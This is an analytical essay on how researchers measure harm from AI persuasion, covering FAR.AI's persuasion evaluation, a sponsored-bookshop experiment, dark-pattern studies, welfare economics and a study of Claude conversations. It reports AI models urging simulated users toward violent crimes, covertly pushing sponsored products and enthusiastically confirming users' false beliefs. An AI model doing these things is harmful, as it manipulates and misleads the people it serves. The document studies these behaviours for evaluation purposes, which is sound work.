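There is also a practical reason to measure tactics. Developers can examine what a model writes before they release it, whereas losses may take months to appear, among users whose circumstances the developer doesn't know. Developers can also correct the tactics they find, for example by training a model not to invent deadlines, but they can't do much about which customers will need their savings in the spring.

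Kowal, Timm and colleagues argue in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), a post for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, that a trial with human participants can also miss the people most at risk. An attempt that seems to fail in testing may still plant a doubt or work on a vulnerable person who wasn't in the sample. For the most dangerous topics, such as recruitment to terrorism, even a tiny success rate could be disastrous, and nobody can ethically measure that rate by trying to recruit people.

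### Attempts to persuade on extreme topics

FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval, described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), uses three AI models and no human targets. The model under test tries to persuade, a second model plays a user who starts out disagreeing, and a third decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade. An attempt is anything written with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *APE* page documents a version of the test with the same three roles.

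The test covers 600 statements, from "cake is better than pie" to conspiracy theories and incitement to serious crimes. The final category, which the researchers call non-controversially harmful, includes violence, human trafficking, mass murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused every request for direct help with these crimes, but in 59 of 100 cases it tried to persuade the simulated user to commit them. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse to help with crimes but not done enough to stop it from encouraging them.

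*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, FAR.AI, February 2026) reports newer results. GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro tried in about 90% of cases when set to do little reasoning before answering, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With more reasoning, its rate fell to about 25%, while the GPT and Claude models stayed near zero in both settings. Developers can therefore check a model's propensity before release, but they need to check it under all the settings that customers will use.

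Google had tested the same model and reached a less alarming conclusion in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report explains that Google's framework concentrates on outcome harms because it is about capabilities. It found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than non-AI materials but showed no significant improvement over earlier models, and that it hadn't reached the capability threshold for harmful manipulation. Kowal and colleagues object that some of the error bars span almost the whole chart. The odds of changing someone's mind had more than doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they think the new model probably was more persuasive but Google had too little data to establish it. They are right that a non-significant difference is weak evidence of no difference, but estimates this uncertain aren't strong evidence of an increase either.

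Both findings could be correct, because a model can be willing to argue for atrocities without being better at changing minds than its predecessor. King notes that the Google DeepMind study wasn't meant to test safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety, which the company tests separately.

### What counting tactics and attempts leaves out

The simulated users raise fewer problems here than in a study of efficacy, because the test scores what the persuader writes, not whether the simulated user gives in. They still affect the results somewhat. When Kowal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated user, GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics rose from 64% to 71%. Akbulut and colleagues found a much larger gap in their policy task, where 64.5% of responses under explicit steering contained a manipulative tactic with simulated participants, compared with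 30.3% with real people. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. They also note that they could prompt the model to be more adversarial when no human would read the output, so the two figures may not be fully comparable.

Deciding what counts as manipulation is difficult too. The language model that Akbulut and colleagues used as a judge was 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on borderline responses. Experts who reviewed a small sample agreed slightly more with the judge than with laypeople, but their agreement with the judge was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers who judge tactics rather than harm therefore need a theory of manipulation instead of a theory of welfare, and people disagree about how to apply that too.

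FAR.AI's yes-or-no question, whether a message tries to persuade, is easier to judge. Its automated judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time, but it was hardly ever right when the researchers asked it to rate how strongly a message tried to persuade on a 100-point scale. The test therefore scores a clumsy paragraph the same as a brilliant one. That is fine for checking whether a model refuses, but much less helpful for estimating danger.

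A list of tactics can also omit the one that causes the harm. The subscription chatbot told two lies. Its midnight deadline is a clear case of false urgency. Its claim that the man's bank offered no monitoring is the main reason he paid for something he already had, but it doesn't fit any of the eight tactics, even though Akbulut and colleagues define deception as a form of manipulation. This kind of omission could matter a great deal in practice. In their experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false.

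FAR.AI can treat an attempt at persuasion as bad in itself because its test uses topics, such as mass murder, that people can recognize as wrong without a theory of well-being. In most of these cases, the victims would suffer rather than the person the AI persuades. The test measures how readily a model will encourage someone to hurt others, which is important but isn't harm to the person persuaded. When the subject is an investment fund or a sleep tablet, researchers can't tell from the topic alone whether persuading someone is bad for them. They also have to find out something about the person who chose it.

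## Judging by what the target chooses

Revealed preference, the standard that infers a person's interests from her choices, began as a way to study demand. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying demand from purchases alone, without guessing what buyers were thinking. If a shopper takes an apple when an orange at the same price is next to it, economists treat her as preferring the apple. Many economists later used this approach to judge welfare as well as to predict sales.

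### Why trust people's choices?

People know much about their own lives that no questionnaire will capture. The investor in the earlier example knows how well she slept during the last crash, whether her landlord is about to sell, and whether her brother would lend her the deposit. Her choice of fund takes this into account, at least roughly. A researcher who marks her choice as a mistake is claiming to know better than she does, with much less information.

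A real choice also requires giving something up, unlike a survey answer. Anyone can say in a survey that she would pay extra for free-range eggs, but in the shop she has to spend the money. Experimenters who adopt this standard therefore usually want participants to choose between things they will really receive.

Defenders of revealed preference also worry that evaluators will impose their own tastes. Researchers may be richer or more cautious than the people they study. If they count lottery tickets or romance novels as harms, they will condemn an AI for selling these things to people who enjoy them. The FTC's reluctance to second-guess consumers' decisions reflects a similar concern.

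Taken literally, though, the standard would never count successful persuasion as harmful, because anyone who says yes has made a choice. Researchers therefore need something to compare that choice with, and they commonly get it in one of two ways.

Researchers can compare the targets' choices with those of a control group, as studies of efficacy do, and assume that people choose what is good for them when the AI hasn't influenced them. If 70 of 100 people pick the stable fund on their own but only 30 of 100 do after talking with an AI, by this standard the AI left at least 40 people in 100 worse off.

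Alternatively, researchers can offer to buy back what the person picked and see what price they accept. If people whom the AI persuaded will sell for less than people who chose on their own, the AI probably left them with things they value less. This method and a comparison of choices can give opposite answers. Comparing choices shows how many decisions the AI changed, while prices give some idea of how much the change mattered to people.

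### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used both methods. They recruited 2,012 people in the US who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one to receive after the study. The catalogue contained 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored.

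The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five versions of the shop:

- Search: an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top.
- Neutral chat: an AI assistant showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- Persuasive chat: the assistant had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never to disclose this.
- Labelled chat: the assistant pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label.
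- Subtle chat: the assistant had instructions to push without raising suspicion.

In the chat versions, participants talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers found no significant differences between the models within any version.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then debriefed them, told them which books were sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. This second choice is an *informed re-choice*, a choice people make again after learning how someone influenced them.

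| | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Subtle chat | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

(Some changes differ slightly from the columns before them because of rounding.)

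The search group is a reasonable baseline because, although its members saw sponsored books first, they chose them only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance, and the difference wasn't significant. Nearly 39 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book after the persuasive chat than in the search group. Someone who takes the search group's choices as the best guide to what readers want would say that the AI left those 39 worse off.

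The dollar offer suggests otherwise. The share of people who kept their book didn't differ significantly between any two groups, and if anything it was higher in the three groups that the AI tried to persuade. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models "generated genuine conviction". They argue that people who had picked a book just to go along with the assistant would readily have taken the money. This is a good argument that people weren't merely complying, but it doesn't show that their conviction was well founded.

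After the debriefing, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after the persuasive chat switched to the dollar, and 5 people switched the other way. In the search group, 10 of about 133 switched to the dollar and 5 switched the other way. So about one in six of those who had kept their book changed their minds in the AI persuasion group, compared with one in thirteen in the search group. Most people in both groups stood by their choice.

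These figures cover everyone in the group, including the 39% who picked an unsponsored book despite the persuasive chat. If the whole net change came from people who picked a sponsored book, the fall among them would be about 8.5 points. That is larger than the average fall across the group, but still far smaller than the effect on which book people picked.

It's also unclear what the fall means. Salvi and colleagues attribute it to *reactance*, or resistance to being manipulated. The neutral assistant had hardly steered anyone, yet the share of people who kept their book fell by 3.2 points in that group too. It fell by 5 points in the labelled group, where people already knew about the sponsorship. Some participants may have given up a book they wanted because they were annoyed to learn they had been in a study of manipulation. Others may have realised that the assistant had oversold the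 book. Either way, they take the dollar, so we can't tell from their choices alone which explanation is right.

### What a one-dollar test can miss

Offering everyone $1 shows only whether they value the book at more than $1, so it misses any loss that doesn't cross that threshold. A reader who would have valued her own pick at $6 but values the sponsored book at $2 has lost $4 of value, but she keeps the book in either case. Another reader's valuation might fall from 80 cents to 10 cents, and he would take the dollar in either case. Losses of this second kind could be common, since about two-thirds of participants took the dollar in each version of the shop. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash.

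The study also can't rule out a modest loss among people near the $1 mark. The persuasive-chat group kept their books 4.6 points more often than the search group, but the 95% interval ran from 4.7 points less often to 13.8 points more often. Salvi and colleagues write that persuaded participants valued their selections "at least as much" as people in the neutral groups, but the data are also compatible with the persuaded group valuing them somewhat less.

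Researchers could get a finer measure by asking each participant to choose between the book and each of several amounts of money, say from 25 cents to $7, and then carrying out one of those choices at random. Participants would have a reason to answer honestly, because any choice might determine what they receive. Researchers could then estimate the book's dollar value to each participant.

Even an exact dollar value would have a serious limitation, because participants decided whether to keep the book right after the assistant praised it, before they had read any of it. In the persuasive chat, descriptions of sponsored books were 43 percentage points more likely than descriptions of other books to include plausible but unverifiable praise, such as a claim about critical reception. A reader who believes the praise has a reason to turn down the dollar, and she may discover her mistake only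 once she is reading the book. An AI that exaggerates skilfully would therefore do better on this test than an honest one.

### Steering people toward a book that may be just as good

Sponsorship was assigned at random, which makes the evidence of steering unusually clear. Sponsored and unsponsored books were equally good on average, so quality can't explain why the persuasive chat raised sales of the sponsored ones. But for the same reason, the experiment can't show that the sponsored books were worse. A reader who asked for fiction about the Second World War saw five well-regarded books that matched her request as closely as the catalogue allowed. The assistant pushed one of them at random, and it could have been a book she would have loved but overlooked.

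Her expected loss is the difference in value to her between the book she would have picked herself and a random one of the five. Suppose the books are worth $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1 to her. If she can tell which is which, she would pick the $5 book on her own. A random book is worth $3 on average, so following the assistant costs her an average of $2. If the descriptions tell her almost nothing about what she will enjoy, her own pick is also worth about $3 on average, and she loses almost nothing by following the assistant.

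Salvi and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that the book suited them, but didn't measure how well people could pick for themselves. Confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 after a search and 3.79 after the persuasive chat, which isn't a significant difference. Letting people swap their book for any of the others they had seen would have been more informative, because the dollar offer compares each book only with cash, not with the book it replaced.

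Real sponsorship isn't random either. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could match products to each user's preferences, which might make the persuasion more effective. It might also make the recommendations better for the user. But a publisher might pay the most to promote books that readers wouldn't otherwise want. The experiment shows that an AI could sell those books too, but not how often sponsors would ask it to.

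### Pushing people toward something they would refuse

Experiments come closer to showing a loss when they promote something that most people turn down. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz did this in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), with an offer much like the one in the budgeting app. They told people taking an online survey that they could have a data protection and identity theft plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee. The participants didn't know that the plan was fictitious.

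The control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which recommended accepting and made people go through extra screens to decline. A third group faced an aggressive one, with more screens, forced waiting and a confusingly worded final question. In a presentation to California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) reported that 11% of the control group accepted, compared with 26% under the mild dark pattern and 42% under the aggressive one.

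By revealed preference, these results are worse for the persuader than the book results. When the choice was easy, 89% of people declined the plan, so of every 100 people shown the aggressive design, about 31 signed up who would otherwise have refused. Nobody in the book study had shown a comparable aversion to the sponsored books.

Some participants avoided the offer by quitting the survey. If researchers count them as declining, acceptance under the aggressive design falls from 42% to 37%, which implies that roughly one person in eight dropped out. Quitting is also an informative choice, since these participants abandoned a paid survey to avoid the offer. An evaluation that excludes them will overstate the share of people who gave in and miss the harm to those who quit.

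Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the monthly fee, and acceptance was about the same at $8.99 as at $2.99. This makes it hard to read the 42% as a sign of what people wanted, because choices show how much people value something only if those choices change with its price. Since tripling the price made little difference, people were probably reacting to the screens rather than weighing up the plan.

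A defender of the plan could argue that the control group chose wrongly. People often dismiss offers in surveys without reading them, and some of those who declined may have needed identity-theft protection. The experiment can't test this objection, because revealed preference treats the uninfluenced choice as right by definition. The results are also weak evidence about conversation, since a confusing button works differently from an argument.

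The European Commission's 2022 study of unfair online practices compared each participant's choice with her own preferences rather than other people's choices. Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *A rise in unfair online commercial practices in the European Union* describes the project, which one of the university's researchers led. In the experiment, 7,430 consumers in six countries stated their preferences and then made a choice about sharing personal data, and the researchers recorded whether the choice contradicted those preferences. Depending on the conditions, dark patterns raised the rate of contradictory choices by 6 to 12 percentage points over a plain design, and a remedy based on greater transparency didn't undo the effect.

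This method is attractive because it can identify the same choice as bad for one person and good for another. It also resembles the legal test of a changed decision. But it relies on stated preferences, and defenders of revealed preference trust choices more because people can state a preference without giving anything up. Someone who says she cares about privacy and then gives away her email address for a small discount may have been manipulated, or she may care less than she said. The plain design provides a partial check, since this kind of exaggeration should be equally common there.

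Experimenters can make the test stricter by asking about prices. Suppose a participant says she would want at least €3 to share her data. The experimenters then offer her two identical entertainment packages, one of which is €2 cheaper but requires the data. If she takes the cheaper package, she has shared her data for €1 less than the minimum she had just named. Economists would call her choices inconsistent. If a manipulative design leads to inconsistent choices more often than a plain one does, it has presumably interfered with people getting what they want. This assumes that participants' preferences stay the same throughout the experiment, but a good persuader might change them.

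### When persuasion changes the yardstick

Suppose a reader would pay at most $5 for a thriller. An AI talks to her about it for ten minutes without lying or telling her anything new about the plot, and afterwards she would pay up to $9. She buys it for $7.

| | By her tastes before | By her tastes after |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the book to her | $5 | $9 |
| Price | $7 | $7 |
| Gain or loss from buying | −$2 | +$2 |

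The AI either cost her $2 or gained her $2, depending on which tastes the researcher uses. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, address this problem for advertising that changes what consumers like. They hold tastes fixed and ask whether advertising improved or worsened consumption, judged first by the tastes people had before it and then by the tastes they had afterwards. The $4 difference between $5 and $9 doesn't measure how much better off she is, because the two figures come from different tastes.

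Their surprising result is that a monopolist will often advertise too much by either standard. Advertising can raise prices, which hurts buyers even if the advertising has made them love the product. Suppose a keener reader would have bought the thriller anyway at $7. After a campaign she values it at $12, but the publisher has used the extra demand to raise the price to $8. Judged by her new tastes, she gets a $12 book for $8 instead of $7, so the campaign has cost her $1.

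The publisher gains that dollar, so it isn't a loss to society as a whole, but the campaign itself also costs money. For a small increase in advertising, the argument comes down to this:

change in total welfare = change in profit − (number sold × change in price)

The last term accounts for the part of the publisher's extra profit that buyers pay through higher prices. A publisher will keep adding advertising until a little more adds nothing to profit. If advertising is still raising the price at that point, a little more lowers total welfare, so the publisher is already advertising too much.

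Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that this argument can fail when there is more than one consumer. Suppose there is only one copy of a book. Ann would pay $10 for it and Bob $8, so Ann gets it. Then an advert makes Bob willing to pay $15, and he outbids her. Judged by people's tastes after the advert, it has moved the book to someone who values it $5 more. Dixit and Norman's analysis leaves out gains of this kind.

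The argument about prices is of little help in most AI persuasion experiments, because the experimenter fixes the price or gives the item away. Researchers then have only the table to rely on, and both of its columns have unattractive consequences.

If researchers judge a person's choices by the tastes he had before he was persuaded, they will count almost any change of taste that affects a choice as harmful. By that standard, a teacher who gets a bored teenager to love Bach harms him when he spends his pocket money on a concert. If researchers use the tastes he has afterward, they will never find that an AI harmed people by thoroughly changing what they want, and the more persuasive the AI is, the less harmful it will appear.

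That second consequence matters especially for systems that learn from users' behaviour. Carroll and colleagues explain that a recommender system trained to maximise engagement may have an incentive to make its users more predictable. It might also draw people into a long video series that they keep watching because of the time they have already spent rather than out of interest. Anyone who judged this system by what its users now choose to watch would give it a high score for the behaviour that critics fear.

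Researchers could cautiously report harm only when a person loses by both her old tastes and her new ones. Under that rule, someone would count as harmed if she paid $10 for a book that she valued at $5 before the persuasion and $9 after it, perhaps because of an invented deadline. But the rule would not settle whether the reader in the table was harmed, and changing what people want is one of the main things a dangerous persuader might do.

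### Becker and Murphy's reply

According to Erfle's *Persuasive Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (1992), advertising appears to change tastes, but economists can't calculate its effect on welfare if tastes change. One solution is to deny that they do. Stigler and Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists should explain changes in behaviour without appealing to changes in taste. Becker and Murphy developed this idea in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993).

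Becker and Murphy treat an advert as something people consume. It can make another product more enjoyable without changing anyone's underlying preferences. For instance, an advert might give a pair of trainers some glamour, and the buyer enjoys both together. On this view, Dixit and Norman leave out the value of the advert itself.

That value can be negative. Some adverts make people feel anxious, guilty or envious, and buying the product brings relief. The invented example below uses the same thriller and measures how well off the reader is, in dollars, before she pays for anything.

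| | No conversation | Pleasant conversation | Unpleasant conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the book | $0 | $1 | −$3 |
| With the book | $5 | $10 | $6 |
| What the book adds | $5 | $9 | $9 |

The book costs $7, so she buys it after either conversation but wouldn't buy it without one. Compared with nobody talking to her, she ends up $3 better off after the pleasant conversation and $1 worse off after the unpleasant one. Buying the book was still her best option after the unpleasant conversation, because going without it would have left her $3 worse off. In both cases she would pay up to $9 for the book and refuse a dollar to give it up. Her purchase therefore shows that she was right to buy the book once the conversation had happened, but not whether the conversation was good for her.

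Becker and Murphy's approach suggests testing instead whether people would choose to see the advert. Television viewers often sit through adverts only because a programme comes with them, which suggests that the adverts alone aren't worth their time. In an AI experiment, researchers could tell participants what the assistant was trying to do, then ask whether they want to talk with it again or how much they would pay to avoid it. In the book study, people rated the persuasive chat 4.16 out of 5 and the search page 3.85. But most hadn't noticed any bias, so they were rating an assistant they thought was on their side.

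The reply works best for adverts that change how it feels to own something or go without it, and is much less convincing for deception. When the budgeting app's chatbot told the man that his bank offered no identity-theft monitoring, it gave him a false belief about where he could get something he already wanted. It didn't change what he wanted or make the subscription more enjoyable.

### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

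In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to judge what is better for people without any account of the tastes behind their choices. They define a choice situation as a set of options together with the conditions in which someone chooses, such as the order of a list or the presence of a salesperson. Under their rule, option x is better for a person than option y if, in all the choice situations that count, she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, the rule doesn't rank them.

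Suppose a reader can choose between a mystery and a sponsored thriller. She picks the mystery on a search page, the thriller after talking with an AI, and the mystery again after a debriefing.

| Situations that count | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All three | No ranking, since she chose each book at least once |
| Search and debriefing | The mystery is better, so the AI harmed her |
| Conversation with the AI | The thriller is better, so the AI helped her |

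Under this rule, researchers don't have to pick one of the target's conflicting choices and call it her preference, which is a real advantage. But successful persuasion almost always produces such a conflict, because it gets the target to choose something she would otherwise have refused. If every situation counts, researchers using the rule will therefore hardly ever find that persuasion harmed anyone. To reach a verdict, they have to exclude some situations, and which ones they exclude determines the verdict.

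Excluding situations can add rankings but never remove them, because it leaves a person fewer chances to contradict herself. A researcher who wants a clear answer can always get one by excluding enough situations, which is a good reason to write down the exclusion rule before looking at anyone's choices.

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude situations where there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. That seems right when the AI lies. If it tells the reader that critics hated the mystery when they loved it, her choice of the thriller is weak evidence of which book is better for her.

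Lies were rare in the book study, however. The persuasive chat gave demonstrably false praise only 3 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing the others. The tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about its rivals and describing them flatly. It is hard to say whether someone misunderstands her options when an assistant is enthusiastic about one book and dull about four, since a friend who loved a novel might talk in much the same way.

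There are also reasons to exclude the other two choices. The reader may have skimmed the search results and known almost nothing about the thriller. After the debriefing, she may have rejected it out of irritation. Someone who works for the sponsor could make both points in good faith and conclude that she gave the thriller proper attention only during the conversation.

A rule that excludes every choice a person makes under manipulation uses a judgement about process harm to decide whether there was outcome harm, and the results can be perverse. Barnhill's patient refused his heart medicine until a nurse flirted with him. If the flirtation disqualifies his decision to take it, only his refusals count, and the rule implies that he was better off without the medicine. He might well disagree a week later, after recovering and thinking it over.

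## Judging by what the target endorses on reflection

A week after taking his medicine, Barnhill's patient can judge the nurse's flirtation better than he could at the time, because he knows how the treatment turned out, he has had time to think, and the nurse is no longer flirting with him. If he says he is glad he took the pills, that is a good reason to think the nurse left him no worse off, but a researcher should also take it seriously if he says he wishes she had left him alone.

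Reflective endorsement, like revealed preference, lets the target decide whether she was harmed, but only once she has the facts and some time to think. Researchers can therefore discount a choice she made because someone lied to her or rushed her. They can also count regret, which people often feel later and which the original choice doesn't show.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made a version of this standard famous in *Nudge* (2008), their book on steering people's choices without taking options away. A nudge might be a reminder, a warning or a default that people can opt out of. They wrote that it should aim to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that the ultimate goal is people's welfare, and that their own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which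 may find a better route than the driver would but lets her pick the destination.

The philosopher Peter Railton worked out a more exact account in the 1980s. In an essay later included in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003), he observes that his own wants often reflect "ignorance, confusion, or lack of consideration, as hindsight attests". He therefore defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he saw his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning (quoted in Shemmer, 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*).

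Railton's account repeats "want" because what counts is what a fully informed self would want for the person as he actually is, not what that self wants for itself. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems, which doesn't make proving theorems good for the labourer. Similarly, a version of our investor who knew everything about finance might enjoy trading, but she would presumably advise the actual investor to protect her deposit.

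No experiment can produce a fully informed participant. Shemmer reports an objection by philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati that nobody could be fully informed even in principle, because that would require experiencing many incompatible lives from the inside. A debriefing supplies only a few missing facts, which may be enough when a man didn't know that his bank already gives him identity-theft monitoring for free, but probably not when an AI has talked someone into leaving her husband.

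### Approving of the outcome and approving of the influence

The patient may be glad he took the medicine and still resent how the nurse got him to take it. An investor who loses money on a broker's honest advice may wish she had ignored it but still agree that the broker treated her fairly.

Researchers need to ask separately whether the target would make the same choice again now that she knows the facts, and whether she would have agreed to the conversation had she known what the AI was trying to do. If they ask only whether she is happy with what happened, she may say no because she dislikes the AI's hidden instructions, even if she wants to keep the fund she chose. They would then record a bad outcome when she objects only to the method.

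A participant's view of the influence on her is evidence about process harm but doesn't settle the matter, since people sometimes forgive a lie that wronged them. It also has to be a view of her own conversation. Sunstein cites surveys in which strong majorities in several countries supported nudges toward healthy living. The economist Robert Sugden (2017), in a reply also titled *Better off, as judged by themselves*, suspects that some of these people think nudges are good for others and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. A participant might likewise agree that AI systems should encourage saving and still object to what one of them said to her.

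### Asking before, straight after and later

Researchers can record people's goals before the AI can influence them. If the investor writes down that she needs $900 in the spring, her move to $800 in the risky fund conflicts with that goal, because a bad market would leave her short. Sunstein thinks that many people have such clear aims, or know that they struggle with self-control. One of his invented characters, a student called Joan, would like to drink less but finds it hard. A chatbot that talked Joan into another night out would work against her recorded goal even if she enjoyed the evening.

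Recorded goals can't show whether someone had a good reason to change her mind. Sunstein also imagines Jonathan, who likes phoning friends while driving until vivid warnings change his mind, and who then can't imagine why anyone would do it. As with the reader whose taste for a thriller changed, the verdict depends on whether researchers use his earlier or later views. Most people would favor his later views, but only because they know that phoning while driving can cause crashes.

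Informed re-choice tests whether people keep their decision after learning the facts in the debriefing. In the bookshop experiment, about 5 people in 100 on balance gave up their book at this point, but it was unclear whether they doubted the book or resented the assistant. Researchers could separate the two motives by first supplying the facts the AI left out and letting participants choose again, then disclosing the hidden instructions and letting them choose once more. Changes after the first step would mostly reflect what people think of the product, and changes after the second what they think of the AI's conduct, although some people might reasonably trust the product less when they learn who was promoting it.

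Asking about regret days or weeks later gives people time to live with the choice and the AI's influence time to fade. But people judge past decisions partly by how they turned out, which can depend on luck. The investor with $800 in the risky fund will probably be pleased if it ends the year up and sorry if it ends down, although she made the same decision either way. Experimenters who control the payoffs can randomly assign each participant a good or bad market, then compare regret between the persuaded group and the control group. If 30% of the persuaded group and 20% of the control group wish they had chosen differently, the AI probably accounts for about 10 percentage points of the persuaded group's regret. Some participants won't answer the later survey, and those who feel cheated may be especially likely to ignore it.

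### Paying to be influenced again

None of these methods puts a price on the influence itself. One way to do that is to offer people more of it, as *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2016) did with home energy reports. These are one-page letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. The leading provider was sending them to 15 million households. Evaluators usually compared the value of the energy saved with the cost of running the programme, and ignored what recipients gave up to save energy and how the letters made them feel.

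The experiment covered 19,929 households that bought gas from a utility in New York State. A random half received up to four reports over the winter of 2014–15. Allcott and Kessler then offered seven choices between a cheque alone and four more reports with a cheque. They asked only people who had already received a winter of reports, because those people knew what the reports were like. Someone who prefers the reports plus $9 to a $10 cheque values the reports at $1 or more, while someone who prefers a $9 cheque to the reports plus $10 is giving up $1 to avoid them. The researchers carried out one of each respondent's choices.

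*The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs and promotes randomised trials, gives the final results. Households would pay about $2.80 on average for a second year of reports. One in five would pay at least $9, while 34% preferred not to receive the reports even for free. Yet only 16 of the roughly 10,000 households in the programme had opted out by the following September. Treating failure to opt out as endorsement would therefore have been wrong for about a third of households.

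The households also saved more on gas than they were willing to pay for the energy reports. Allcott and Kessler used the difference to measure what people gave up in money, time, comfort and peace of mind to save energy. J-PAL puts this at about $2.10 per household. The reports still had a net benefit of $0.77 per household, but ignoring what people gave up would have overstated the benefit almost fourfold. In the published version, Allcott and Kessler (2019) estimate that the gains from such programmes overall might be overstated by $620 million.

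Some of the cost may have come from the comparison with neighbours. Reminding people of it on the survey form lowered the amount they would pay for the reports by $0.69. But in a phone survey, 49% said they would like the reports less without the comparison, and only 11% said they would like them more. Perhaps people find the comparison interesting and also feel judged by it. Asking only for opinions would have missed this possible discomfort. The estimates depend on extrapolation, since fewer than a quarter of the households answered either survey.

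Other researchers have measured the same thing by letting people avoid an appeal. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), whose experiment Allcott and Kessler describe, measured whether people avoided opportunities to donate. They concluded that door-to-door fundraising can reduce welfare overall even while it raises money. The same method could show whether people whom an AI persuaded to give to Save the Children were glad of the conversation or gave to end an awkward moment.

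Recipients of an energy report can see that it is meant to reduce their energy use. In a study of covert persuasion, researchers would have to debrief participants before asking what another conversation is worth to them.

### Regret in real conversations with Claude

Outside the laboratory, people talk with AI systems about things that matter to them, and nobody debriefs them afterwards. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, and their colleagues looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025.

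They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't match her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic growth ahead of nature when that isn't what she really thinks, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

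The parts of this definition about values and actions are close to reflective endorsement, since the researchers treat values as something each person has to discover for herself. The part about accurate beliefs doesn't depend on her approval, so someone who is delighted with a false conspiracy theory she learned from a chatbot still counts as disempowered.

Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each relevant conversation. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. Typically, the user brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves and Claude enthusiastically confirmed it. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs appeared in about one in 2,000 conversations, and signs that they had acted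 against their own values in about one in 5,500.

Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back upset, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing, even though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Measuring harm by regret would have missed most cases of false belief, which was the more common problem.

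Ratings were no better as a guide. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had actually taken on false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, but the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so the low ratings aren't surprising.

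For the same reason, the regretted messages are weak evidence of how often people regret letting an AI write for them. The cases leave out people who were glad of Claude's wording and people who regretted it but never told Claude. Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound. The study also has no comparison group, and people also regret many messages they write without AI.

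### Is there a considered view to find?

If users go on believing a falsehood, researchers can check that belief against the facts. Many choices have no comparable standard, and the target may not have a considered view for researchers to discover. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a psychological shell that makes mistakes. Economists who accept this picture hope to remove the mistakes and recover what the inner agent wants, but the three critics doubt that this agent exists.

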